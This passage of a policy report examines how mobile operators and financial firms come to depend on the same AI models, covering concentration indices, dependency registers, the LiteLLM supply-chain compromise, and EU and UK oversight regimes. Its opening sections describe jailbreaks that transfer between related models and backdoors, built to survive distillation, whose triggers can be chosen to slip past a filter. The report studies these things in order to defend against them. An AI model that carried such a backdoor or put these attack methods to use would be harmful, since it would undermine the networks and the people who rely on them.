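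Part of this fall may be due to weak or missing safeguards rather than shared weaknesses. A model that answers the harmful request without an attack counts as already defeated. If distillation weakened the safeguards of two models in a group of four, the attacker would need only two attacks instead of four, even if the other two had nothing in common. The six less varied models also appear to have had no safety training.

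Other results suggest this isn't the whole explanation. When 20 digit-recognition programs learned from one teacher, the number of attacks needed fell substantially, although each program remained about as hard to attack as before. In a group of ten small language models, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while systemic robustness, measured at 85% of the group, fell by 15.0%.

The figures have other limits:

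- **Open models.** The researchers used models that anyone can download, and the attacker had full access to them. An outsider would find a private model harder to attack.
- **Harmful requests.** The tests measured whether models would answer questions they should refuse. A network application that makes a bad decision fails in a different way.
- **Estimates only.** The search picks one attack at a time and may miss a better combination. For eight models, it could use about three times as many attacks as necessary even if it made the best choice at every step. A better search might therefore find that fewer attacks are enough.
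- **Inconsistent details.** The main text gives the second teacher as Claude Opus 4.6, while parts of the appendix give Opus 4.5. The two parts also differ on which set of harmful requests the researchers used.

The direction of the result is more convincing than the exact numbers, partly because a separate study found a similar link. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 20 open models with more than 10,000 prompts designed to get past their safeguards. When two models processed ordinary text in very similar ways, the prompts that worked best on one were a good guide to what would work on the other. This was also true of some dissimilar pairs, so a low similarity score doesn't guarantee separate weaknesses.

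In one experiment, a student model was trained on a teacher model's answers to harmless instructions. Attacks prepared on the student became more effective against the teacher, although the student had never been trained on the teacher's harmful answers. Removing dangerous material from the training data therefore doesn't stop attacks from transferring between models. Keeping a model private also gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can prepare attacks on a related public model.

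An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model receives a particular signal, called a trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes backdoors designed to survive distillation. They passed strongly from teacher model to student model, even when the student learned from kinds of data that the attacker hadn't anticipated. If two unrelated suppliers used the same compromised teacher, their customers could get models with the same backdoor.

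### Ready-made applications for the radio network

Mobile networks could face a similar danger from the applications that operators buy for their RAN controllers. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, argue that training a good controller application takes far more computing than one operator can sustain. They describe a growing market in pretrained applications from outside vendors and open collections of models. If several operators chose the same application, a backdoor in it could end up in all their networks.

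This concern is reasonable, but Uddin and colleagues give no sales figures for this market. Some operators also write their own applications, as Verizon did for its handover rApp.

Open RAN's security rules address part of the problem. Gajjar and colleagues explain that an application needs a certificate signed by the operator before it can use the faster controller, and that the controller can check whether anyone has altered the software package. These checks establish where an application came from, but not how it will behave. Harmful code can stay inactive until after the checks, and most controllers don't monitor how applications behave once they are running. Phone app stores have the same problem, and malicious apps still get through their reviews.

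An application with too many permissions can spread the damage inside one network. Many applications read the same store of network measurements. If one that only needs to read them can also change them, it can corrupt the data all the others rely on.

In testbed and emulator experiments, including those by Gajjar and colleagues, attacks have degraded both xApps and rApps, in some cases despite training meant to make the models resistant. But the attacks targeted each application separately.

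#### A filter that needs no access to the model

An operator usually can't look inside a purchased application, so Uddin and colleagues propose a filter that works outside it. The operator runs the application in a trusted test cell and records the normal patterns in its measurements. In live service, the filter removes anything that doesn't fit those patterns before the application receives the data. A backdoor stays inactive if its trigger is in what the filter removes.

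The filter restored normal performance against all four kinds of backdoor tested. However, the main tests assumed that the trigger lay outside the normal patterns. When the trigger overlapped with those patterns, the filter became less effective, and its alarm eventually did no better than chance. An attacker who knew about the filter would presumably prefer an overlapping trigger. The tested application was also very simple, with only two possible actions.

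A fixed limit in the base station, like the one proposed for the AI that switches off cells, would work without detecting a backdoor's trigger. But it can't stop the backdoor from doing harm through permitted commands, such as steering slightly too many phones to a busy cell.

#### Has anyone tested one attack on several operators?

We found no published study of one attack against several operators' AI systems. The closest is *Rogue Cell* (2025), which considers a network whose parts belong to different operators. In its testbed, a rogue cell reports false performance figures, causing a traffic-steering application to send it more than its fair share of phones. This shows that one participant can manipulate an application that others depend on, but not how many separate networks the same attack would work against, because the testbed had only one application to attack.

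The shared test that operators could use to measure accidental failures would need to change for this purpose, because testers would have to search the models for weaknesses as well as record their answers to a fixed set of cases. Operators would probably agree to this only if it were done in a secure laboratory. The testers could publish the score and withhold the attacks, much as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues intend to.

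### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The best recent evidence about a compromised AI component comes from outside telecoms and concerns LiteLLM, open-source software that lets a program use AI models from many companies through one interface. Like the common layer in TM Forum's MODaaS design, LiteLLM makes models easy to swap, but every request goes through it.

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the LiteLLM compromise to a campaign that began on 19 March with a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their own code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers believe the attackers used the compromised scanner to get the access they needed to publish software in LiteLLM's name.

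On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site where programmers download Python software. The malicious code collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed it and sent them to the attackers.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM package. The first warning came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's maintainers put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure fits the number of downloads better. LiteLLM normally has 15–20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,500–2,000 a minute, and 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be about 3,000 a minute.

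If the downloads were spread evenly, about 62,000 of them came before anyone reported a problem. The number of affected companies was probably much smaller, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

The danger to each user depended on how they had installed the software:

| How the user got LiteLLM | Exposed? |
|---|---|
| Installed the newest version during the attack | Yes |
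| Installed another program that fetched the newest version | Yes, perhaps without knowing it |
| Kept an earlier version | No |
| Used the official packaged system, with a fixed list of components | No |
| Used the maintainers' hosted service | No |

PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations fetched whatever version was newest. The other users had the same component but were protected from this attack because they chose when to update it.

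PyPI also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing any new version. That would have protected users against both the LiteLLM attack and a similar attack on the telnyx package three days later, which lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes. The wait would also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises users to let those through sooner. Waiting works only if someone else examines the new version in the meantime.

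In their last updates, from late March, the maintainers still described the investigation as active, so the route through Trivy is their best explanation, not a final finding. Neither they nor PyPI reports any effect on a telecom network. An operator that used such a component to manage its network could have faced a more serious problem, because the stolen keys might have included those that control network equipment.

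### Inspecting and repairing one component for everyone

The same incident also supports the case for sharing. Thirteen users reported the malicious versions to PyPI, which could then block them for everyone at once. If 25 companies had each written their own software for this job, no single attack would have reached them all, but a small company might have taken far longer to notice that someone had tampered with its code. The incident is better evidence for the benefit of having many users than any from the telecom blueprints so far.

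LiteLLM's maintainers paused all releases, replaced their access keys and brought in the security company Mandiant. They checked 40 earlier packages and system images against the public source code and found them clean. On 30 March, they announced a new version built through a release process with stronger controls. They also began signing the system images so that users can verify their origin. Few individual operators could do all this within a week, and every user benefited from one team's work.

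But the maintainers couldn't undo the theft. Each affected user had to replace every password and key on the computers involved, much as CrowdStrike's customers had to recover their own machines. PyPI warns that attackers use stolen keys to compromise further packages, so the damage can spread to people who never installed LiteLLM.

Central inspection can also give a false sense of security. In this case, the likely way in was a security scanner, a tool that developers use as a precaution. If 25 operators relied on one laboratory to inspect a shared application, an attacker would have a strong reason to target the laboratory.

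Signing has a more limited benefit. It can expose a version that someone published outside the normal process, as happened with LiteLLM, but not harmful code that a dishonest supplier added before signing or that an attacker slipped into the normal process. Operators therefore also need to test how the application behaves.

These benefits are harder to get with a trained model than with ordinary software. LiteLLM's maintainers could compare each package with readable source code to see whether anything had been added. A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers, and engineers can't tell whether it contains a backdoor by reading them. They have to test the model's behaviour, and their tests may never include the input that triggers the backdoor.

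A repair also spreads less reliably than the original weakness. If a developer finds a backdoor in a teacher model and removes it, models that have already learned it from the teacher still have it. Their suppliers would have to find out about the problem, retrain the models and send new versions to every operator. A supplier that kept no record of which teacher it used might not realise that its product was affected.

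## Who can see and limit dependence across a sector?

A mobile operator can list its own suppliers, but not its rivals'. If all four operators in a country relied on one AI model, each could manage its own risk carefully without knowing that the other three networks would fail along with it. Companies, standards bodies and regulators could each address this, but people disagree about who should.

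Operators know their own networks best and can act fastest. An operator's contract can require the supplier to announce changes to a model in advance and keep the previous version available. The operator can also switch the model off on a quiet night to test how the network runs without it, which no outsider could safely do. Even in finance, which has well-developed rules on shared suppliers, firms stay responsible for the risks their suppliers bring, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*.

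But an operator doesn't bear the harm its choice adds to a joint outage. In the earlier accident example, if three operators already share a system, a fourth that joins them cuts its own risk to a fifth of what it was, but roughly doubles the expected harm from people being unable to call for help.

Standards bodies can set requirements for every supplier before operators buy anything. TM Forum, for instance, could use its unfinished MODaaS certification rules to require suppliers to declare which model each product contains and show that the network can run without that model. Germany's new rule for solar inverters is a good precedent because nobody had to tell households which inverter to buy. However, membership is voluntary, many members sell the products being certified, and a standards body doesn't know how many networks have installed a given model.

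Regulators can demand answers from every operator and combine the results. This was the argument for direct oversight in finance. According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, concluded in 2021 that growing reliance on a few cloud and other providers could make the system less stable unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly. But regulators usually know less about the technology than the companies do, and a mistake in a mandatory rule affects everyone who must follow it, as happened with the 50.2 Hz rule.

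### Four vendors, two models

Suppose each of the four operators buys its AI from a different vendor, but three of the vendors have built their products on the same foundation model. A fault in that model could affect three networks, and a regulator that counted only vendors would miss the overlap.

A concentration index makes the difference visible. It is the sum of the squared shares, where each share is the fraction of the sector that depends on one vendor, model or other item. If the operators are the same size:

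- **By vendor:** 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.25
- **By model:** 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625

The index is the chance that two customers picked at random depend on the same item. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized alternatives that would produce the same index. Here the country has four vendors but the equivalent of only 1.6 models.

The index also depends on the operators' sizes. If they have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of customers, the index by vendor is 0.30. The index by model is 0.82 if the smallest operator is the one with a different model, and 0.52 if the largest operator is.

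Competition authorities use the same index to judge mergers, and US authorities call a market highly concentrated when the index is above 0.18. Four operators of equal size, each using a different model, would exceed that threshold, so a telecom regulator would need to set its own.

The index also treats two models with different names as completely separate. Models trained from the same teacher model or on similar data may still fail together, so 0.625 is better read as a minimum.

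### What a register would need to record

To calculate the index by model, someone has to know which model each operator uses. A register of dependencies could record the models and other things that operators might share. The entries below are invented and continue the earlier example, with operators of equal size.

| What the register records | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C | Operator D | Index |
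|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Vendor 1 | Vendor 2 | Vendor 3 | Vendor 4 | 0.25 |
| Model | M | M | M | N | 0.625 |
| Version | M 2.1 | M 2.1 | M 2.0 | N 5.0 | 0.375 |
| Host | Cloud X | Cloud X | Own servers | Cloud X | 0.625 |
| Shared software library | L | L | L | L | 1 |
| Who controls updates | Developer of M | Developer of M | Operator C | Vendor 4 | 0.375 |
| What works without the model | Fixed rules | A second product, also built on M | Fixed rules | Saved settings | – |

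Operator D would lose its AI along with A and B if Cloud X failed, even though having its own vendor and model makes it look independent. All four operators also use library L. Operator C shares a model with A and B but decides for itself when to update, so a bad overnight update from the developer would not reach it.

Operator B has the most serious problem because it has paid another vendor for a backup that runs on the same model as the system it is meant to replace. B may not know this, and a regulator could find out only by comparing the model entry with the fallback entry.

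The last row matters more than any of the indices, because a shared library is fairly harmless if every base station can keep working without it. The register should also record how much work the fallback can handle, since a listed fallback may be far too small. The US payment system has this problem. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that Fedwire, the US central bank's transfer system, carries an average of 886,695 transfers a day. A few private alternatives exist, but they couldn't take all the traffic if Fedwire went down.

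The same article gives a reason to record who can withdraw a model. In June 2026, Anthropic was negotiating with the US government to bring its Mythos and Fable models back online after the Commerce Department imposed export controls. A customer's own testing would not have revealed this risk, because it came from a legal decision. Two vendors that had both built on Mythos would have lost it at the same time. *Χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026), an article in the Cypriot newspaper Politis, reports that EU financial supervisors warned this autumn that relying on technology suppliers outside Europe could make a geopolitical crisis worse. A regulator could calculate the index by country as well as by company.

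### What suppliers keep to themselves

An operator can report only what its vendor tells it, and vendors have several reasons to say little:

- **The model inside the product.** A customer who knew it might buy from the developer directly. The vendor may also want to be free to switch to a cheaper model without asking anyone.
- **Training data and teacher models.** These are trade secrets, and disclosure can bring legal trouble. Some leading developers forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so a vendor that has done so will probably not advertise it.
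- **The full list of software components.** The list would help an attacker who knew of a flaw in one of them.
- **Other customers.** Contracts often require secrecy, and operators don't want rivals to know their plans.

Secrecy about components has a security benefit, but secrecy about the model inside a product mainly protects the vendor's margin. All of these reasons for secrecy are weaker for a confidential report to a regulator than for a public one.

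Suppliers sometimes don't mention an important detail, such as the certificate in O2's Ericsson software. Outsiders can find it just as hard to discover what a model was derived from, so a register that relied on suppliers' declarations would need occasional checks, such as comparing the models' wrong answers.

### How finance does it

Banks and insurers have depended on a small group of technology companies for years, and their supervisors have done more than most to identify those companies.

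#### The EU's registers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It makes every financial firm it covers keep a register of its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT). The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, use the registers to find suppliers whose failure would affect the whole sector. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), from the securities authority, the first round worked like this:

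1. The ESAs collected the registers that firms maintain.
2. With national authorities, they assessed how important each supplier was to the system, whether it supported critical functions and how easily firms could replace it.
3. They notified the suppliers they considered critical, which could then object.
4. They made their final decisions and published the list on 18 November 2025.

The list had 19 companies. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) mentions Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group among them.

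The register covers subcontractors as well as direct suppliers. Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, a copy of the legal text, includes separate templates for the supply chain behind a service and for the assessment of services that support critical functions. If three vendors used the same model on its developer's servers, the developer could appear as a subcontractor in all three supply chains, and supervisors could see the shared dependence.

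Supervisors would miss a shared dependence if vendors had each downloaded the same open model and run it themselves, because there would be no subcontractor to list. The service codes wouldn't reveal it either. According to EBA's *Register of ICT Services*, firms label each service with a code from S01 to S19, but these cover broad types such as software licences and cloud services, and none is specific to AI models. EIOPA, the insurance authority, has confirmed that firms can't enter a type that isn't on the list. Firms may record extra information for their own risk management, but supervisors can't get a sector-wide count from entries that only some firms make.

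Requiring more information would add to the burden of reporting. The ESAs' *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024) records that the authorities reduced the information in the register after firms responded to a consultation. A field for the model and version would also go out of date quickly. If a developer released a new version every two months and firms reported once a year, most entries would be wrong most of the time.

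#### What the EU can make a supplier do

Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) describes the ESAs' role as direct oversight of a supplier's risk management, including how it reports incidents, uses subcontractors and secures its systems. Under DORA, the ESAs can demand information from the supplier, inspect it, and impose daily penalties if it refuses. But they can only recommend changes to how the supplier works. If it ignores their recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it.

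That is a weak threat against the kind of supplier the ESAs designate, one that customers can't leave quickly. Location is another difficulty. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

Incident reports are DORA's other source of evidence. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* counts 3,383 major incidents, about a third of which affected more than one country. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026) adds that almost a third began with a failure at a third party and two-thirds caused little or no disruption for customers.

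"Almost a third" is not the common-cause share, because a third party's failure may affect only one bank, while a single cloud outage that hit 50 banks could produce 50 reports. Supervisors would have to group the reports by cause to tell how often firms fail together. Countries and sectors also still report incidents differently. Even so, these reports are far closer to the data needed than the handful of famous outages available for telecoms.

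#### The UK's critical third parties

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee them. The regulators can gather information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules for these suppliers.

The first four suppliers, the UK or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, came under this regime on 13 July 2026. The FCA says they were included because many firms rely on the same services, so one failure could affect many of them at once (*UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). A second round on 17 November added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms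 as critical third parties*, 2026).

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| First suppliers designated | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Number of suppliers | 19 in the first list | 9 after two rounds |
| Who decides | The ESAs, from firms' registers | The Treasury, after consulting regulators and suppliers |
| What supervisors oversee | Risk management and governance | The resilience of specific services |

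Both regimes are too new to have much of an enforcement record. The ESAs' announcement refers to examinations still to come, and the UK regulators have overseen their first four suppliers for only a few months. In January 2026, UK and EU authorities signed an agreement to work together, which should help because several companies are on both lists.

The November round moved the UK regime a little closer to the problem of shared AI. Reuters' *Le Royaume-Uni désigne la plateforme Aladdin de BlackRock et Bloomberg* reports that the BlackRock designation covers Aladdin, a platform that many financial institutions use to manage investments. Aladdin helps people make decisions, whereas a cloud provider mostly keeps computers running. But Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) describes the rules as about operational resilience, so they mainly aim to keep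 services available. A platform that stayed online could comply with them even if it led every customer to the same bad decision.

Form3, the payment processor among the nine, says it runs its services across several cloud providers at the same time. This design reduces its dependence on the other eight.

#### What supervisors know about AI

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, financial firms reported that outside suppliers provided a third of their AI uses, up from 17% two years earlier. The three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions of model suppliers, while the top three cloud suppliers accounted for 73% of cloud mentions. Nearly half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

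These figures are the closest thing in finance to a concentration index for AI, but like a count of vendors, they can miss dependence on a model built into another company's product. A bank that buys a fraud detector might name the company that sold it but not the developer of the model inside.

Later warnings have been more specific about the danger than about its size. Mint (2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report said traders using similar models might all buy or sell together in a crisis. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) explains that Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January that the UK government designate critical AI and cloud providers. The committee later welcomed the first designations and said that specific AI firms might need to be designated too. Google and Microsoft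 develop AI models, but this is not the main business of any of the nine designated suppliers.

Linklaters notes that from 2027, UK firms will have to report more about the third parties they rely on. This would be a good opportunity to ask which AI models those third parties use in their products.

### Powers over telecoms and electricity

Telecoms and electricity regulators have strong powers over individual companies, but much weaker powers to address problems caused by what several companies have in common.

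| Rules | Main powers | Must anyone count operators on the same AI model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 Directive | Authorities can inspect operators, demand information and order improvements | No |
| EU: AI Act | Duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure and for developers of the most advanced models | No |
| UK: telecom security law | Ofcom can demand information and inspect, and ministers can restrict a supplier on national security grounds | No |
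| UK: network security rules for energy | Regulators can inspect operators and order improvements | No |
| US: telecom rules | The communications regulator collects outage reports and restricts equipment from listed companies | No |
| US: grid reliability standards | Grid companies must manage supply-chain risks to important computers, or face fines | No |

NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law that covers telecoms and energy, requires operators to manage the security of their supply chains. Each operator can do this without knowing about the others' supply chains. The law also allows national authorities to assess a critical technology supply chain together. They could probably use this to study AI models across mobile networks, but they are not obliged to.

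In 2020, EU countries set a precedent for looking at the whole sector when they agreed on recommended security measures for 5G. The measures include having each operator use several equipment suppliers and keeping a balance of suppliers in each country. They concern radios and core networks, not AI, but the national balance is the same idea as the concentration index.

A bill that the UK government introduced in November 2025 would let regulators designate critical suppliers in sectors such as energy. This would extend part of the approach used in finance to other infrastructure. Like the financial regime, the bill focuses on suppliers, so three vendors that rely on the same AI model would still be treated as three separate suppliers.

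#### Why the AI Act doesn't fill the gap

The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to describe risks from the most capable models, rather than a sector's dependence on a shared design. As Hacker and colleagues explain, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has the relevant capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties to manage it. The accompanying code of practice specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

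A model that switches off mobile cells would need far less training than the threshold, so it could run in every network in Europe and still fall outside these rules. Hacker and colleagues warn that the threshold may overlook smaller systems deeply integrated into critical infrastructure. They also point out that a model can lose its status when more advanced ones appear, even if people use it as much as before. Infrastructure companies often keep equipment for many years, so they may be the last users of a model that no longer counts as advanced.

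The Act gives some weight to how widely people use a model. The European Commission can consider the number of business users, and the law presumes that a model has a wide reach once it has 10,000 in the EU. But if all four operators in a country used one model, they would count as only four business users. Hacker and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's law on online platforms, which applies its systemic duties to services with at least 45 million monthly users. For infrastructure, the equivalent measure would be the number of people who depend on the operators.

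The Act's duties for high-risk AI are more promising, since they cover safety components in electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers to register these systems with national authorities. The entry identifies the product and its provider, but private operators don't have to register that they use it. An authority could therefore know that a product exists without knowing how many networks depend on it.

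None of the rules in the table requires a regulator to measure how much operators across a sector rely on the same AI model. DORA, which covers finance, comes closest, but it measures reliance on companies rather than on models. Regulators that can already demand information may not need a new law to start, since they could ask every operator the same questions on the same day. Operators would then have to get the answers from their vendors, which would be much easier for operators with a contractual right to them.

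### What intervention could cost

#### Weaker products

The bluntest remedy is to limit how many operators may use one model. Suppose all four operators use a product that fails in 0.2% of months, and a regulator orders two of them to switch to a product that has no faults in common with it. If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each operator's outages, the order makes the country worse off whenever the second product is less reliable than the first.

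For the three people at an accident, the order reduces expected harm as long as the second product fails in less than about 1.4% of months, which is roughly seven times the first product's failure rate. The margin shrinks if the two products share some faults, and experiments with AI models suggest that they usually would.

Ordering an operator to replace a working system is risky because the change itself could cause an outage. Rogers lost its whole network in the middle of an upgrade. A limit can also be unfair, because the first two operators would keep the product they had chosen while the other two, perhaps the smallest, would have to use something else.

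Governments have already limited one supplier's share of mobile networks, though for national security reasons. In January 2020, the UK decided to cap equipment from high-risk suppliers, mainly Huawei, at 35% of the radio access network. Six months later, it ordered operators to remove Huawei from 5G altogether by the end of 2027. This may have been right for security, but it left operators with fewer suppliers to choose from. If three suppliers with equal shares become two, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration rises from 0.33 to 0.5. A rule that bans an AI developer could increase concentration in the same way.

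Regulators can act without choosing anyone's product. They could require operators to stagger updates so that no change reaches every network in the same week, or to show that emergency calls still work with the AI switched off. Limits on sharing an architecture make sense mainly where no independent fallback is possible.

#### False reassurance

Designation may lead customers to think the government vouches for a supplier. Mondaq's account of the UK regime warns firms not to treat designation as a substitute for their own checks. If they did, it could attract more customers to the suppliers that regulators already worry about. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* quotes the Treasury's intention to designate "only a small number" of suppliers. This keeps supervision manageable but leaves a smaller company's shared model unsupervised until many firms depend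 on it.

Supervisors and firms also need to keep dividing the work of monitoring concentration, because a bank can see that it buys too much from one company, but only the authority can see that every bank does. EU guidelines published in September for non-technology services give the task to both, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026).

#### A list worth stealing

An attacker who obtained a register showing that three operators run the same version of the same model would know where to begin and which of them had no working fallback. Adding details that make the register more useful to a regulator could therefore make a leak more damaging.

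A regulator could replace the names of models in the register with codes. The codes would have to depend on a secret key, because an attacker could otherwise calculate the code for every well-known model and look for matches in the register. The regulator could store the key separately.

Publishing only the index is safer but still reveals some information. With four operators of equal size, the index can take only five values, each corresponding to one pattern of sharing. A figure of 0.625 would reveal that three operators share a model, though not which three or which model. In a sector this small, the regulator should probably keep the figure private and tell the affected operators directly. Operator B would need to learn only that its backup depends on the same model as its main system.
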